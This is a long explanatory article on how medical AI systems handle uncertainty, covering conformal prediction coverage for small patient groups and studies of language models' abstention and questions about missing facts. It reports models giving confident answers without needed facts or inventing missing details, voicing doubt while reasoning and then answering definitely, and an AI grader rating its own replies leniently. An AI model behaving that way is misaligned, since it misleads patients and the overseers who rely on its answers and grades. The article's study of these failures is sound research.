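Jones and colleagues got better results with models trained to minimise the error of the worst-performing group. Letting these models decline cases improved accuracy in every group, though a small gap remained on the X-rays. This training requires cases labelled by group, so it cannot help a group with no cases in the training data.

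Later papers propose other remedies. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proposes that whenever a system declines more cases, its error should fall for every group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence thresholds disadvantage small groups most, and proposes deciding their cases consistently with those of the larger groups they belong to. That seems risky for populations missing from the training data, because it could mean treating a baby like the average patient.

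Declining the same share of patients in every group is not a good goal either. If a system is wrong more often about children, it should decline a larger share of them. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) shows that groups have equal rates of declining at every threshold only if their confidence scores have the same distribution, and notes that equal rates do not imply equal accuracy.

### Conformal prediction step by step

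A confidence threshold comes with no promise about the error rate. Conformal prediction comes with one: its sets of answers contain the truth at a chosen rate, called the coverage. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works like this for a target of 95%:

1. Hold out *n* cases with known answers that the model has not trained on. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer. A high score means the model did badly.
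3. Sort the scores and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold, where *k* = (*n* + 1) × 0.95, rounded up.
4. For a new patient, calculate the same score for every possible answer, and put each answer that scores at or below the threshold in the set.
5. Act alone if the set has exactly one member. Otherwise, pass the case to a clinician.

With 99 calibration cases, *k* is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.80, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%. A patient with probabilities of 90% for "normal" and 10% for "pneumonia" gets the set {normal}, and the system acts. A patient with probabilities of 60% and 40% gets both answers and goes to a clinician. The patient from the earlier example, with a one in three chance of a rare disease, also gets both answers and goes to a clinician, since 33% is above 20%. But if the rare disease is not on the model's list of answers,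 no set can contain it.

The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 95%

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces large sets. It assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the 100 patients is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

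The guarantee applies to all prediction sets taken together, but an autonomous system acts only on sets with one answer. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives the example of a yes-or-no test with a 90% target. The method could meet the target by giving 80% of patients only the correct answer, 10% only the wrong answer and 10% both answers. It could also meet the target by giving 90% of patients both answers and 10% only the wrong answer, in which case every answer the system acted on would be wrong. In the paper's experiments, single-answer sets were more reliable than average, but the method does not guarantee this.

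An autonomous system needs a limit on errors among the cases it answers. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, set one for a language model by testing each possible threshold for answering on calibration questions and keeping only those where a statistical test ruled out an error rate above 15%. Among medical exam questions on which eight sampled answers all agreed, the system answered 55% and got 9% of those wrong. This test is hard to pass for small groups, because ruling out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 answered cases from the group, even with no mistakes.

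Exchangeability also fails easily. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five kidney disease models with a 90% coverage target. Coverage was 80% to 98% on patients from the original dataset and 21% to 25% on patients from another dataset. The drop is often much smaller. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, coverage fell from 90% to 84% on a separate collection of images taken with a different kind of device.

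Conformal prediction can still give useful measures of confidence when its guarantee no longer holds. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* describes a lymphoma classifier that made 129 errors on 789 samples from an outside dataset. The conformal method flagged 112 of those errors as uncertain. This is good evidence for using the method as a warning, but a clinic could not have known in advance that it would work so well.

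### How 95% overall can mean 55% for children

The guarantee can fail a small group even when every assumption holds. Suppose 98% of a clinic's patients are adults and 2% are children, in the calibration cases as well as in use. The sets contain the right answer for 95.8% of adults and 55% of children:

0.98 × 95.8% + 0.02 × 55% = 95.0%

| | Patients | Right answer in the set | Right answer missing |
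|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 9,800 | 9,388 | 412 |
| Children | 200 | 110 | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,498 | 502 |

The clinic meets its 95% target overall, but the sets of possible answers leave out the right one for 90 of the 200 children. If one of these sets contains only one answer, the system acts on that wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, give a formula for how bad this can get. If a group makes up a share *π* of patients and the allowed miss rate is *α*, the group's coverage can fall short of the target by at most

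*α* × (1 − *π*) / *π*

If overall coverage meets a 95% target, coverage for a group that makes up half of all patients can be at most 5 percentage points below the target. For a group that makes up 2% of patients, the same calculation gives 245 points, so the overall target sets no limit. If children were 2% of patients, coverage could be zero for children and 96.9% for adults, and the total would still be 95%.

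Rare diagnoses have the same problem. Mehrtens and colleagues calibrated a skin classifier on 500 images covering seven conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for common moles and below it for the other six conditions, including melanoma. In a system meant to detect cancer, coverage matters more for melanoma than for moles.

The shortfall can be small. *Mind the Gap* (2025) measured coverage by specialty for language models answering clinical questions, with a 90% target. Llama 3.1, an older open model, reached 87.6% in paediatrics and 89.7% in obstetrics and gynaecology. A DeepSeek model reached 96.6% and 93.1% respectively. Questions like these mostly test published knowledge, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models would do with real patients' records or scans.

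### A separate threshold for each group

The direct fix is to run the method separately for each group, so that children's prediction sets depend only on children's scores. Researchers call this Mondrian conformal prediction. If new children are exchangeable with the children in the calibration data, the 95% guarantee holds for children as well as for the clinic as a whole.

The drawback is that each group needs its own calibration cases. With 18 children, *k* is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there is no 19th score. The only set that keeps the guarantee contains every possible answer, so the system defers every child. With 19 children, *k* is 19, and the threshold is the highest of their scores. A 90% target needs at least 9 cases, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

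Some software uses the highest available score even when there are too few cases. The sets then look informative, but average coverage drops to *n* / (*n* + 1), which is 91% with 10 children and 50% with one. An autonomous system is safer if it returns every possible answer and defers.

Nineteen cases are also far too few for a stable result. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but as *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) stresses, a clinic depends on the one that was actually drawn. With 19 cases and a 95% target, about one calibration set in seven gives true coverage below 90%. With 99 cases it is about one in 40, and with 999 it is less than one in a million.

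Even large collections can have too few examples of some conditions. In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) used 23,254 skin images, including 11,557 of ordinary moles and 239 of dermatofibroma, a harmless skin lump. They held out 1,488 images for calibration. If those had the same mix as the whole collection, about 15 would show dermatofibroma, too few to set a separate 95% threshold for that condition.

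A developer can lower the target instead. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* uses a target of 80% for a small group of lung cancer patients, because 90% or 95% would have left many more of them with both possible answers. That may be reasonable for advising an oncologist, but a one-in-five miss rate would be hard to defend in a system acting alone.

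In their Alzheimer's study, Zhong, Wang and colleagues found that both methods often fell short. They forecast brain and memory measurements in two cohorts, of 400 and 658 people, and used conformal prediction to put a range around each forecast. They then checked how often the ranges contained the true measurements in the highest-risk group for each of nine characteristics. At least one of the two standard methods missed its target in 57 of 68 checks. Group-by-group calibration did worse overall because many groups had too few calibration cases. It fell short in 71% of the high-risk groups, compared with 44% for a single threshold.

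For people aged 80 and over, a single threshold with a 90% target gave coverage of about 85% in both cohorts. Separate thresholds gave 89% in one cohort and 83% in the other. Coverage was worst for people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Their own threshold, with a 95% target, covered only 58% of visits in the smaller cohort.

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025), an earlier study of brain volumes, found that calibrating each group separately consistently reached its target where a single threshold did not. Group size may explain the difference.

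Zhong, Wang and colleagues corrected most of the shortfall in coverage with two changes. They rotated patients between training and calibration, which raised the typical number of calibration visits per group from about 17 to 78. They also never let a group's threshold fall below the one for everyone. Coverage for the over-80s rose to 92–93% when the target was 90%, and coverage for people with two copies of APOE4 rose from 58% to 93% when the target was 95%. The ranges became wider, in one group about twice as wide as with a single threshold. The changes did not fully correct coverage for the smallest combinations, such as gene carriers with severe symptoms, who had about 12 calibration cases.

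Dividing patients into smaller groups soon makes the prediction sets too large to be useful. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) predicted how long hospital patients would wait for intensive care. There were three possible answers, and the sets were meant to contain the correct one 90% of the time. With a single threshold, coverage in groups defined by race, sex and insurance missed that target by 27 percentage points on average. Calibrating for every combination of those groups reduced the error to 20 points, but the sets then contained an average of 2.8 of the three answers. Their own method, which lets patients with similar patterns of error share calibration data, missed by 0.8 points with 1.1 answers per set. When a population is missing from the data, though, nobody knows which patients have similar errors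 and could share their calibration data with it.

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, offer a compromise for rare diagnoses, with thresholds partway between a single threshold for all diagnoses and a separate one for each. In their tests on photographs of plants and animals, this gave rare classes better coverage without enormous prediction sets, but it does not guarantee 95% coverage for any one class.

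Setting a separate threshold for each group also requires knowing which patients belong to it. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the method to overlapping groups and to groups defined by a trait that wasn't directly observed. That could help with pregnancy, since the record may support only an estimate of whether a patient is pregnant.

### Reweighting for a known shift

Sometimes a developer has some cases from a group that will be much more common in the new clinic. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) handles this by weighting each calibration case by how common such patients are in the new clinic divided by how common they are in the calibration data.

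Suppose the calibration data have 980 adults and 20 children, and the new clinic sees equal numbers of each. An adult's weight is 0.50 / 0.98 = 0.51, and a child's is 0.50 / 0.02 = 25. The 20 children now count for as much as the 980 adults, but they are still only 20 children. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here it gives about 78, so the 1,000 cases provide roughly as much stability as 78 unweighted ones. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this loss as a consequence of weighting. The guarantee applies to the clinic's patients as a whole, so children could still have lower coverage than adults.

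Weighting corrects for a different mix of patients, but not for a finding that means something different in the new group, such as a heart-to-chest ratio of 55% in a newborn. This may be why weighting sometimes doesn't help. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested a pancreatic cancer classifier on a new cohort with a coverage target of 95%. Coverage was 84.7% with group-by-group calibration, and adding weights did not change it.

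With no children in the calibration data, the weight would be 0.50 / 0, which is undefined. *JAWS* (2022) requires the new distribution to be absolutely continuous with respect to the old one, meaning that any kind of patient who can turn up in the clinic must have had some chance of being in the calibration data. If the developer left children out, this condition fails, and adding more adults does not restore it. The only set with guaranteed coverage for a child then contains every possible answer, so the system has to defer.

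## Whether language models notice the limits of what they know

A language model can ask for missing information, which an image classifier cannot do. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child with a fever, the model needs the child's weight, because a common dose of 15 mg per kilogram is 60 mg for a 4 kg baby and 300 mg for a 20 kg child. It also needs the age, because a 4 kg baby is probably only a few weeks old, and a fever at that age is an emergency.

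Developers can look for three other signs that a language model has reached its limits. It may state low confidence, give different answers when asked the same question again, or find no source to support an answer. A model can do very well on medical exams without showing these signs, because an exam question normally contains every fact needed to answer it.

### Exam questions and half-finished messages

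Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, directly compared exam questions with health conversations. The exam part used 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and a second version of each in which Afrasyab replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers is correct". For the conversation part, Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. A good reply would mention the gap, ask about it or hedge, while a definite answer counted as over-commitment.

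| Model | Exam questions right | Chose a wrong option when the right one was missing | Over-committed in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 12% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 11% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 6% | 33% |

Exam scores were almost the same for all four models, while over-commitment in conversation ranged from 8% to 33%. Claude Opus 4.8 did worst on exam questions where the right option was missing and best in conversation, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did the opposite. The gap between those two on the exam questions remained when the number of questions rose from 100 to 300 (15.7% against 7.7%). A developer therefore cannot use altered exam questions as a substitute for testing conversations. The exam instructions also warned the models that the right answer might be missing, which patients don't do.

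The conversation figures probably flatter the models, because other AI models graded the replies. On a sample of 50 replies, the four AI graders accepted between 66% and 84%. Two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%, so the stricter one thought nearly half the replies were too confident. Self-grading made things worse. GPT-5.5 over-committed in 14% of conversations according to GPT-5.5, and in 30% according to the other three graders. (The table leaves out each model's grade of itself.)

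Deleting half a message doesn't always remove the information needed to answer it. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened messages and judged that 14 were still answerable. But the over-commitment rate hardly changed when the analysis kept only clinical questions that lacked necessary information (21%, against 24% for the whole sample).

Other studies screen out incomplete questions before testing. In *Beyond accuracy* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026), ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 answered 360 questions from 120 women who had recently given birth. The researchers excluded questions with substantial information gaps and allowed no follow-up, so ChatGPT's good ratings apply to fairly complete questions. Real messages are often less complete. *MATRI* (2026) draws on 781 questions sent to a WhatsApp-based pregnancy service and describes them as frequently short, with symptoms or the stage of pregnancy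 sometimes left out.

### Asking for age, weight or stage of pregnancy

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on 222 short questions in late 2024. About a third of the questions concerned babies and children, and 44 concerned pregnancy or breastfeeding. Physicians judged 21.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers problematic, compared with 27.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% for GPT-4o and 43.2% for Llama 3. The most common fault was failing to ask for information the answer depended on.

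All four chatbots failed the question "What should you do when you're pregnant and you bleed?" The likely causes of bleeding in the first weeks differ from those in the last three months, so a useful answer has to start by asking how far along the woman is. Another parent asked how to get mucus out of a child's throat. GPT-4o suggested water, soup and herbal tea without asking how old the child was, though these are dangerous for young babies.

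Only one physician graded each answer, and all four models are now two years old. But newer models make similar mistakes. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) compared replies from seven models with replies that a medical expert prepared from the same text. The expert gave useful help without assuming unknown facts about the patient, while the models often treated those facts as known. Giving the models more medical background reduced their errors but didn't eliminate them, as one would expect, since that background doesn't include facts about the individual patient, such as whether she is pregnant.

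Researchers usually score this behaviour with a second AI model that follows a checklist. The checklist in *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning* (2025) covers whether the user has left out age, weight, pregnancy or breastfeeding, and whether the reply asks for the most informative missing fact. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) gives its top marks only to replies that ask about important missing information, such as allergies, before making a recommendation. It makes an exception for emergencies, when sending the patient to hospital comes first.

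A model could do well on such a checklist by asking every patient twenty questions, but many would give up before the end. The ATLAS system for older adults, described in *Coupled Graph--Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (2026), asks only for missing facts that could change a medication decision.

A developer can approximate this without building a new system:

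1. Take the patient's request as written, for example a lisinopril renewal for a 34-year-old woman.
2. Run it through the model twice, once with "she is pregnant" added and once with "she is not pregnant".
3. If the two decisions differ, ask her. If they match, pregnancy does not affect this request.

The decisions should differ for lisinopril and match for a saline nasal spray. But the check fails if the model ignores the added sentence.

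### Facts the model has but does not use

Language models without extra training largely ignore facts about the patient. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge if a prescription is safe for a given patient. It has 5,001 scenarios covering 87 common medicines, each with a 20-item patient profile that includes age, pregnancy, allergies and kidney function. Removing the profile barely changed the accuracy of models without extra training. They seemed to react more to the wording of a case, or to the mere presence of a profile, than to the profile's contents. The tests used open models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters, so the results do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

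This causes false alarms as well as misses. Llama 3.3, the largest model tested, caught 88.1% of the unsafe prescriptions but flagged 33.4% of the safe ones. MedGemma, a small model trained on medical material, caught 92.3% and flagged 38.6%. If a system like that handled renewals, more than a third of the patients with safe prescriptions would have to wait for a clinician.

Khosravi and colleagues improved the models' performance by training them in two stages. The models first trained on worked examples that tied each risk to the item in the profile that caused it, then learned to write out the evidence for each of 17 risks before deciding whether to flag it. After training, Qwen3, a 14-billion-parameter model, caught 96.0% of unsafe prescriptions, up from 83.2%, and its false alarms fell from 15.0% to 7.2%. None of the medicines in the test appeared in the training cases, so the model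 had not simply memorised the answers.

The scenarios include age and weight limits on doses, but the overall figures do not show how well the models handled children's doses. The profile supplies the relevant facts, so a good result also does not show that a model would ask for a missing one.

Counting words in a reply is a poor way to check whether a model has used a fact. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, on advice about giving up smoking. The models named prescription drugs in 62% to 90% of their replies to pregnant users, about as often as in replies to other users. But a reply that names a drug may be warning against it. When the researchers added an instruction covering medical exceptions and read the new replies, they found Grok 4.3 had mostly stopped naming the drugs, while the other five models named them and told pregnant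 users not to take them. A word count would score these two reasonable responses very differently.

### Urgency and contraindications in women's health

Sometimes the patient has supplied the important fact and the model has to connect it to a danger. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models on 47 women's health scenarios written with clinicians. Each model answered every scenario three times, and an AI grader scored the 3,100 usable answers on 23 criteria.

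Depending on the model, 88.7% to 100% of answers passed on recognising urgency, and 18.4% to 94.3% passed on contraindications, the reasons a treatment would be unsafe for the patient. This is probably because an urgent symptom, such as a fever after egg retrieval, is in the question itself, while the model has to identify the treatment and its contraindications, then check whether any apply to the patient. The grader also failed any answer that did not clearly meet a criterion, so some of the low scores reflect answers that didn't mention contraindications rather than dangerous advice.

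Models with similar total scores differed greatly in safety. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 72.1%, and 12.8% of its answers contained something unsafe or left out something needed for safety. GPT-5.4 came third with 66.8%, but 47.5% of its answers had such a problem. A second AI grader gave the same overall label (correct, partly correct or incorrect) only about half the time, so individual grades are unreliable. But the two graders ranked the models in nearly the same order, which matters because the main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes from the same company as the two top-ranked models and might favor them.

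An earlier test seems to contradict the good results on urgency. In *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025), 13 models failed about 60% of 96 questions, and all of them struggled with questions about missed urgency. GPT-5 did best, passing 53.1%.

The way Gruber and colleagues chose their questions explains much of this. Experts wrote 345 questions, and a randomly chosen model answered each one. The researchers kept only the 96 questions answered wrongly and discarded the other 249 (72.2%), so every urgency question in the final set was one where a model had already missed the urgency. The 60% failure rate therefore measures performance on hard questions, and the original error rate of about 28% is closer to what an ordinary user would have met. A pass means only that the answer avoided the particular mistake the expert had found.

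### Declining to answer

General tests of abstention mix answerable and unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 such datasets and tested 20 models from the period of GPT-4o and o1. It measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model withheld a definite answer. Recall was close to zero on MediQ, a medical dataset with key details missing.

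Larger models were hardly better than small ones at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse, by an average of 24% in the two models that the researchers compared with their earlier versions. These models sometimes invented the missing details, or expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. A monitoring system that reads only the final answer would miss that doubt.

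In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that adding an option to abstain to medical exam questions generally increased language models' uncertainty much more than removing details needed for the answer did. They measured uncertainty by the number of answers in each conformal prediction set. The models included GPT-4.1 and others released around the same time.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on Arctic science and found similar behavior. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36.1% to 48.5%, and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised these rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. The increase was statistically clear for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra.

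ChatGPT Astra looks the most cautious of the eight, but how often it abstains is only weakly related to whether a question has a right answer. If half of all questions had no right answer, about 54% of its abstentions would fall on those questions, compared with 50% if it abstained at random. Some of its other abstentions may have been sensible, since the model may have been unable to answer those questions correctly. Still, a clinic that referred patients whenever the model abstained would send many of them to a doctor for little gain in safety.

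Results are more encouraging on the test of factual knowledge introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which penalises wrong guesses. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly (68%) but scores 46, while Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer correctly and scores 54. If each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, Fable 5.1 is wrong on about 22% of the questions and Gemini 4 Carbon on at most 12%. The questions cover many fields besides medicine, so the test can show that a model tends to guess but not how it behaves with patients.

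Otherwise accurate models can also fail to abstain. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) asked physicians and AI models to grade written medical answers, with the option of abstaining. The physicians abstained more often on harder questions. The two models whose grades were closest to the physicians' never abstained.

### Stated confidence and repeated answers

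The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one. In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, Vossen, Baraliakos and Polyzou (2026) asked models 54 questions about rheumatic disease in family planning, pregnancy and breastfeeding, each beginning with "Do you feel confident with". GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered a plain "yes" every time, and only Grok distinguished between high and moderate confidence.

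Ten rheumatologists gave all four models average safety scores above 4.1 out of 5, so the models' confidence may have been justified for most of the questions. But if a model expresses confidence in every answer, that confidence cannot help anyone find the weakest of its 54 answers. Asking for a percentage would be a better test, because researchers could then check whether answers given with 60% confidence are wrong more often than those given with 90%. The study did not check whether Grok's "moderate" confidence answers were worse than its "high" confidence ones.

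A developer might prefer the probabilities that the model calculates internally for each possible answer, but these are not always available. Machcha and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study because the company did not release these probabilities.

Repeated sampling works without access to the model's internals. The developer asks the same question several times with some randomness switched on, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how spread out they are. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, a common measure is the entropy:

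*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0. If six answers are to approve a renewal, three to refer the patient and one to lower the dose, the entropy is about 0.90. The system could defer every case whose entropy is above a chosen threshold.

This method detects cases where the model's answers vary, but it misses mistakes that the model makes every time. If a woman does not mention that she is pregnant, and the model assumes that she isn't, it will approve her lisinopril in all ten answers. The entropy will be 0, the same as for a safe renewal. *Unanimously Wrong* found the same problem with complete questions from a medical exam, where all eight samples sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

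Grouping the answers can also go wrong. "Stop taking it and call your doctor" and "call your doctor before your next dose" might count as the same advice or different advice, depending on who or what does the grouping.

### When there is no supporting source

A system can also look for evidence and decline to answer if it finds none. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but unsupported*, tested this with liver injury caused by medicines. They asked five models to rate the risk from 47 drugs, either from memory or using only a packet of abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers. Each model rated every drug three times under each condition, which gave 1,410 answers.

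For 38 of the drugs, the packet contained no direct evidence about liver injury. The models rarely abstained on these drugs when they answered from memory.

| Model | Abstained, from memory | Abstained, limited to the packet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 5.3% | 100% |

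The 100% figures show that the models followed instructions, which is useful, but not that they could notice a lack of direct studies themselves. The instructions stated how many direct studies the packet contained and required the model to abstain or express uncertainty if the number was zero. Shi and colleagues also gave two of the models the abstracts without labels showing how relevant each one was. These models still abstained much more often than when they answered from memory, which is slightly better evidence that they could recognise the gap.

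The researchers also counted how often a model was confident that a drug was low-risk even though reference databases link it to liver injury. Answering from memory, GPT-5.5 did this in 6 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8, and the other three models in 12 each. With the packet, the five models did it in only one case combined.

Those counts overstate the danger. The drugs included cetirizine, a common hay fever tablet, and metformin, both of which very rarely harm the liver. Two experts reviewed 24 of the low-risk answers. One found no inappropriate reassurance and the other found three instances. In one of these, the low rating was defensible, but the model had given a risk score of zero with high confidence.

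An empty search result can also mean the search was poor. When Shi and colleagues searched PubMed again, they found direct evidence for five more drugs, so the original packet had covered only 9 of 14. A model answering from memory may therefore have drawn on real studies that the packet missed. For a pregnant patient, the same flaw could lead a system to report that no human data exist when a registry has published some. That would be a smaller mistake than telling her the drug is safe, but it might lead her to stop a treatment she needs.

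Models limited to the packet never abstained when it contained direct evidence. Four gave a definite risk level in at least 88.9% of their answers, while Qwen3.6-35B did so in only 25.9% and called the risk uncertain in the rest.

This approach would suit medicines in pregnancy, because a program can check whether a drug's label contains human data before the model writes anything. The decision to abstain would then depend on the quality of the search and on someone defining what counts as evidence, rather than on the model detecting gaps in its knowledge.

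### Rare diseases

Language models may be most useful for rare diseases. Because they train on published case reports, they could suggest a diagnosis that a family doctor would not think of.

Evidence for this is still limited, at least in children. Of the 81 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, 6 used language models, 38 used older machine-learning methods and 18 analysed photographs of faces. Only 12 of the 81 included any prospective testing, in which researchers follow new patients instead of looking back at old records. Zhao and colleagues conclude that most of the studies show that a method can work technically, but not that it helps patients. They also warn against ranking the methods by published accuracy, because the methods perform different tasks with different information.

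The information given to a model can make diagnosis look easier than it is. Zhao and colleagues point out that confirming a rare disease may require genetic, biochemical or imaging results that nobody has when a doctor first suspects it. A published case report often includes those results and a list of the symptoms that turned out to matter. A parent might at first write only that the baby is floppy and feeding badly. If the case report was in the model's training data, the model may also be repeating a memorized diagnosis instead of inferring it from the case. A fair comparison with specialists would use unpublished cases and give both sides only what was known at the first visit.

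Many diagnostic tools produce a ranked list of diseases, but a system that acts alone also needs reliable confidence estimates. Suppose the right disease comes first for 50 of 100 patients and in the top ten for 80. A specialist could find the list very helpful, but an autonomous system that always acted on the first entry would be wrong half the time. If the system were well calibrated and reported 90% confidence for 40 of the patients, it could handle those 40, with about four errors, and defer the others.

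Testing a model's confidence only on patients with rare diseases would still not show how reliable it is in a general clinic, where false alarms can outnumber correct diagnoses, as they did with OOD flags. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 patients have a rare disease, and the model confidently names the right one for 8 of them. If it also confidently names a rare disease for 1% of everyone else, only about 7% of its confident rare diagnoses are correct. A test set of only rare-disease patients could not reveal this, because it includes nobody with a common illness. Researchers need to include many patients with similar symptoms but ordinary causes to find out whether a model's confidence in a rare diagnosis is reliable.

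## What the AI should do when it reaches its limit

Recognising an uncertain case helps the patient only if the system then responds well. A single question may resolve the uncertainty in seconds, and a long wait for a clinician can do more harm than the mistake it prevents, so referral is not always the best response.

### Six possible actions

A system can do roughly six things, listed here in the order it should normally consider them:

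1. Ask for the missing fact. A woman renewing a blood pressure medicine can say when her last period began.
2. Order a test. If her period is late, a home pregnancy test gives an answer in minutes.
3. Take a smaller step that someone can reverse. The system releases 14 days of tablets instead of 90 while a clinician looks at the case.
4. Hand over routinely. A pregnant woman with mild acne can wait a week for an appointment.
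5. Hand over urgently. A patient with suicidal thoughts needs a person now.
6. Refuse. The system ends the request and explains where to go instead. This suits requests that nobody should grant, such as one made in another person's name.

Refusal comes last in this order because it leaves nobody working on the patient's problem. Signs of an emergency override the order. For example, a woman with a blood pressure of 165/110 at 34 weeks of pregnancy should not have to answer ten questions before anyone calls her.

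Questions and tests have costs too, and the same fact can be more useful to one decision-maker than to another. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) assigns a cost to each extra piece of information and chooses the combination of decision-maker and information with the lowest expected cost. For example, a patient's age is useless to an X-ray classifier that accepts only images but very useful to a radiologist.

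*Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the AI should seek more information when a case is unusual and act with more restraint when a mistake would do more harm. Nobody has tested this conceptual proposal on patients, but it fits the list above. A strange rash on a healthy adult justifies more questions, while a request for a dangerous drug justifies a handover even if it looks routine.

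The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires companies in its pilots to treat a handover to a person as the system working correctly, and says it writes agreements so that companies gain nothing by making fewer handovers. Patients can also ask for a person at any point without giving a reason. This especially helps people missing from the training data, who may know important facts about themselves that the software's questions don't cover.

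### What a good handover contains

Suppose a 31-year-old woman asks an AI to renew sertraline, a common antidepressant, and mentions that she is seven weeks pregnant. A message reading "patient pregnant, please review" would make the clinician start again from nothing. A better one might read:

> The patient has asked to renew sertraline 100 mg daily. She says she is seven weeks pregnant, but her record does not show it. She has four tablets left and will run out on Thursday. She has had two episodes of severe depression, the second after she stopped treatment in 2022. She has no suicidal thoughts today. She wants to continue but is worried about the baby. Whether she has seen an obstetrician is unknown. The system stopped because its rules exclude pregnancy, and it has not issued any tablets. It advised her not to stop taking sertraline suddenly and to expect a call by Wednesday.

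The note gives a deadline, the reason for stopping, the source of the key fact, what is still unknown, and what the patient expects to happen. It includes psychiatric details because they affect the decision. The MGH Center for Women's Mental Health lists illness history, severity, earlier attempts to stop medication, and personal preference among the factors that should decide whether a woman continues an antidepressant in pregnancy.

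The system also has to confirm that someone has accepted the case. If nobody has opened the note by Wednesday morning, it should alert a second clinician, because the patient runs out of tablets on Thursday.

### When a handover is worth the delay

Let *p* be the chance that the AI makes an error on this case and *q* the chance that the person taking over makes one. Let *C* be the cost of an error and *D* the cost of the delay. If the AI acts, the expected cost is *pC*. If it defers, the expected cost is *qC* + *D*. Deferring is better when

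*p* − *q* > *D* / *C*

This is Chow's rule with the cost of declining split into two parts, the next person's mistakes and the wait.

For the sertraline renewal, suppose *p* = 0.10, *q* = 0.04 and *C* = 100. The error rates differ by 0.06, so the AI should defer if *D* is less than 6. If a clinician can call tomorrow, *D* might be 2, and the expected harm is 4 + 2 = 6 from deferring and 10 from acting alone. If the patient would run out of tablets and wait two weeks, *D* might be 10, which raises the expected harm from deferring to 14 and makes acting alone better.

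A short bridging supply with an urgent review may be better than either. Suppose the AI releases 14 days of tablets and a clinician reviews the case within that time. If the renewal was a mistake, it lasts two weeks at most, so suppose it costs 10 instead of 100. Add 0.5 for the inconvenience of a second pharmacy visit:

0.10 × 10 + 0.04 × 100 + 0.5 = 5.5

| | Short wait (*D* = 2) | Long wait (*D* = 10) |
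|---|---|---|
| AI renews alone | 10 | 10 |
| AI defers | 6 | 14 |
| Bridging supply and urgent review | 5.5 | 5.5 |

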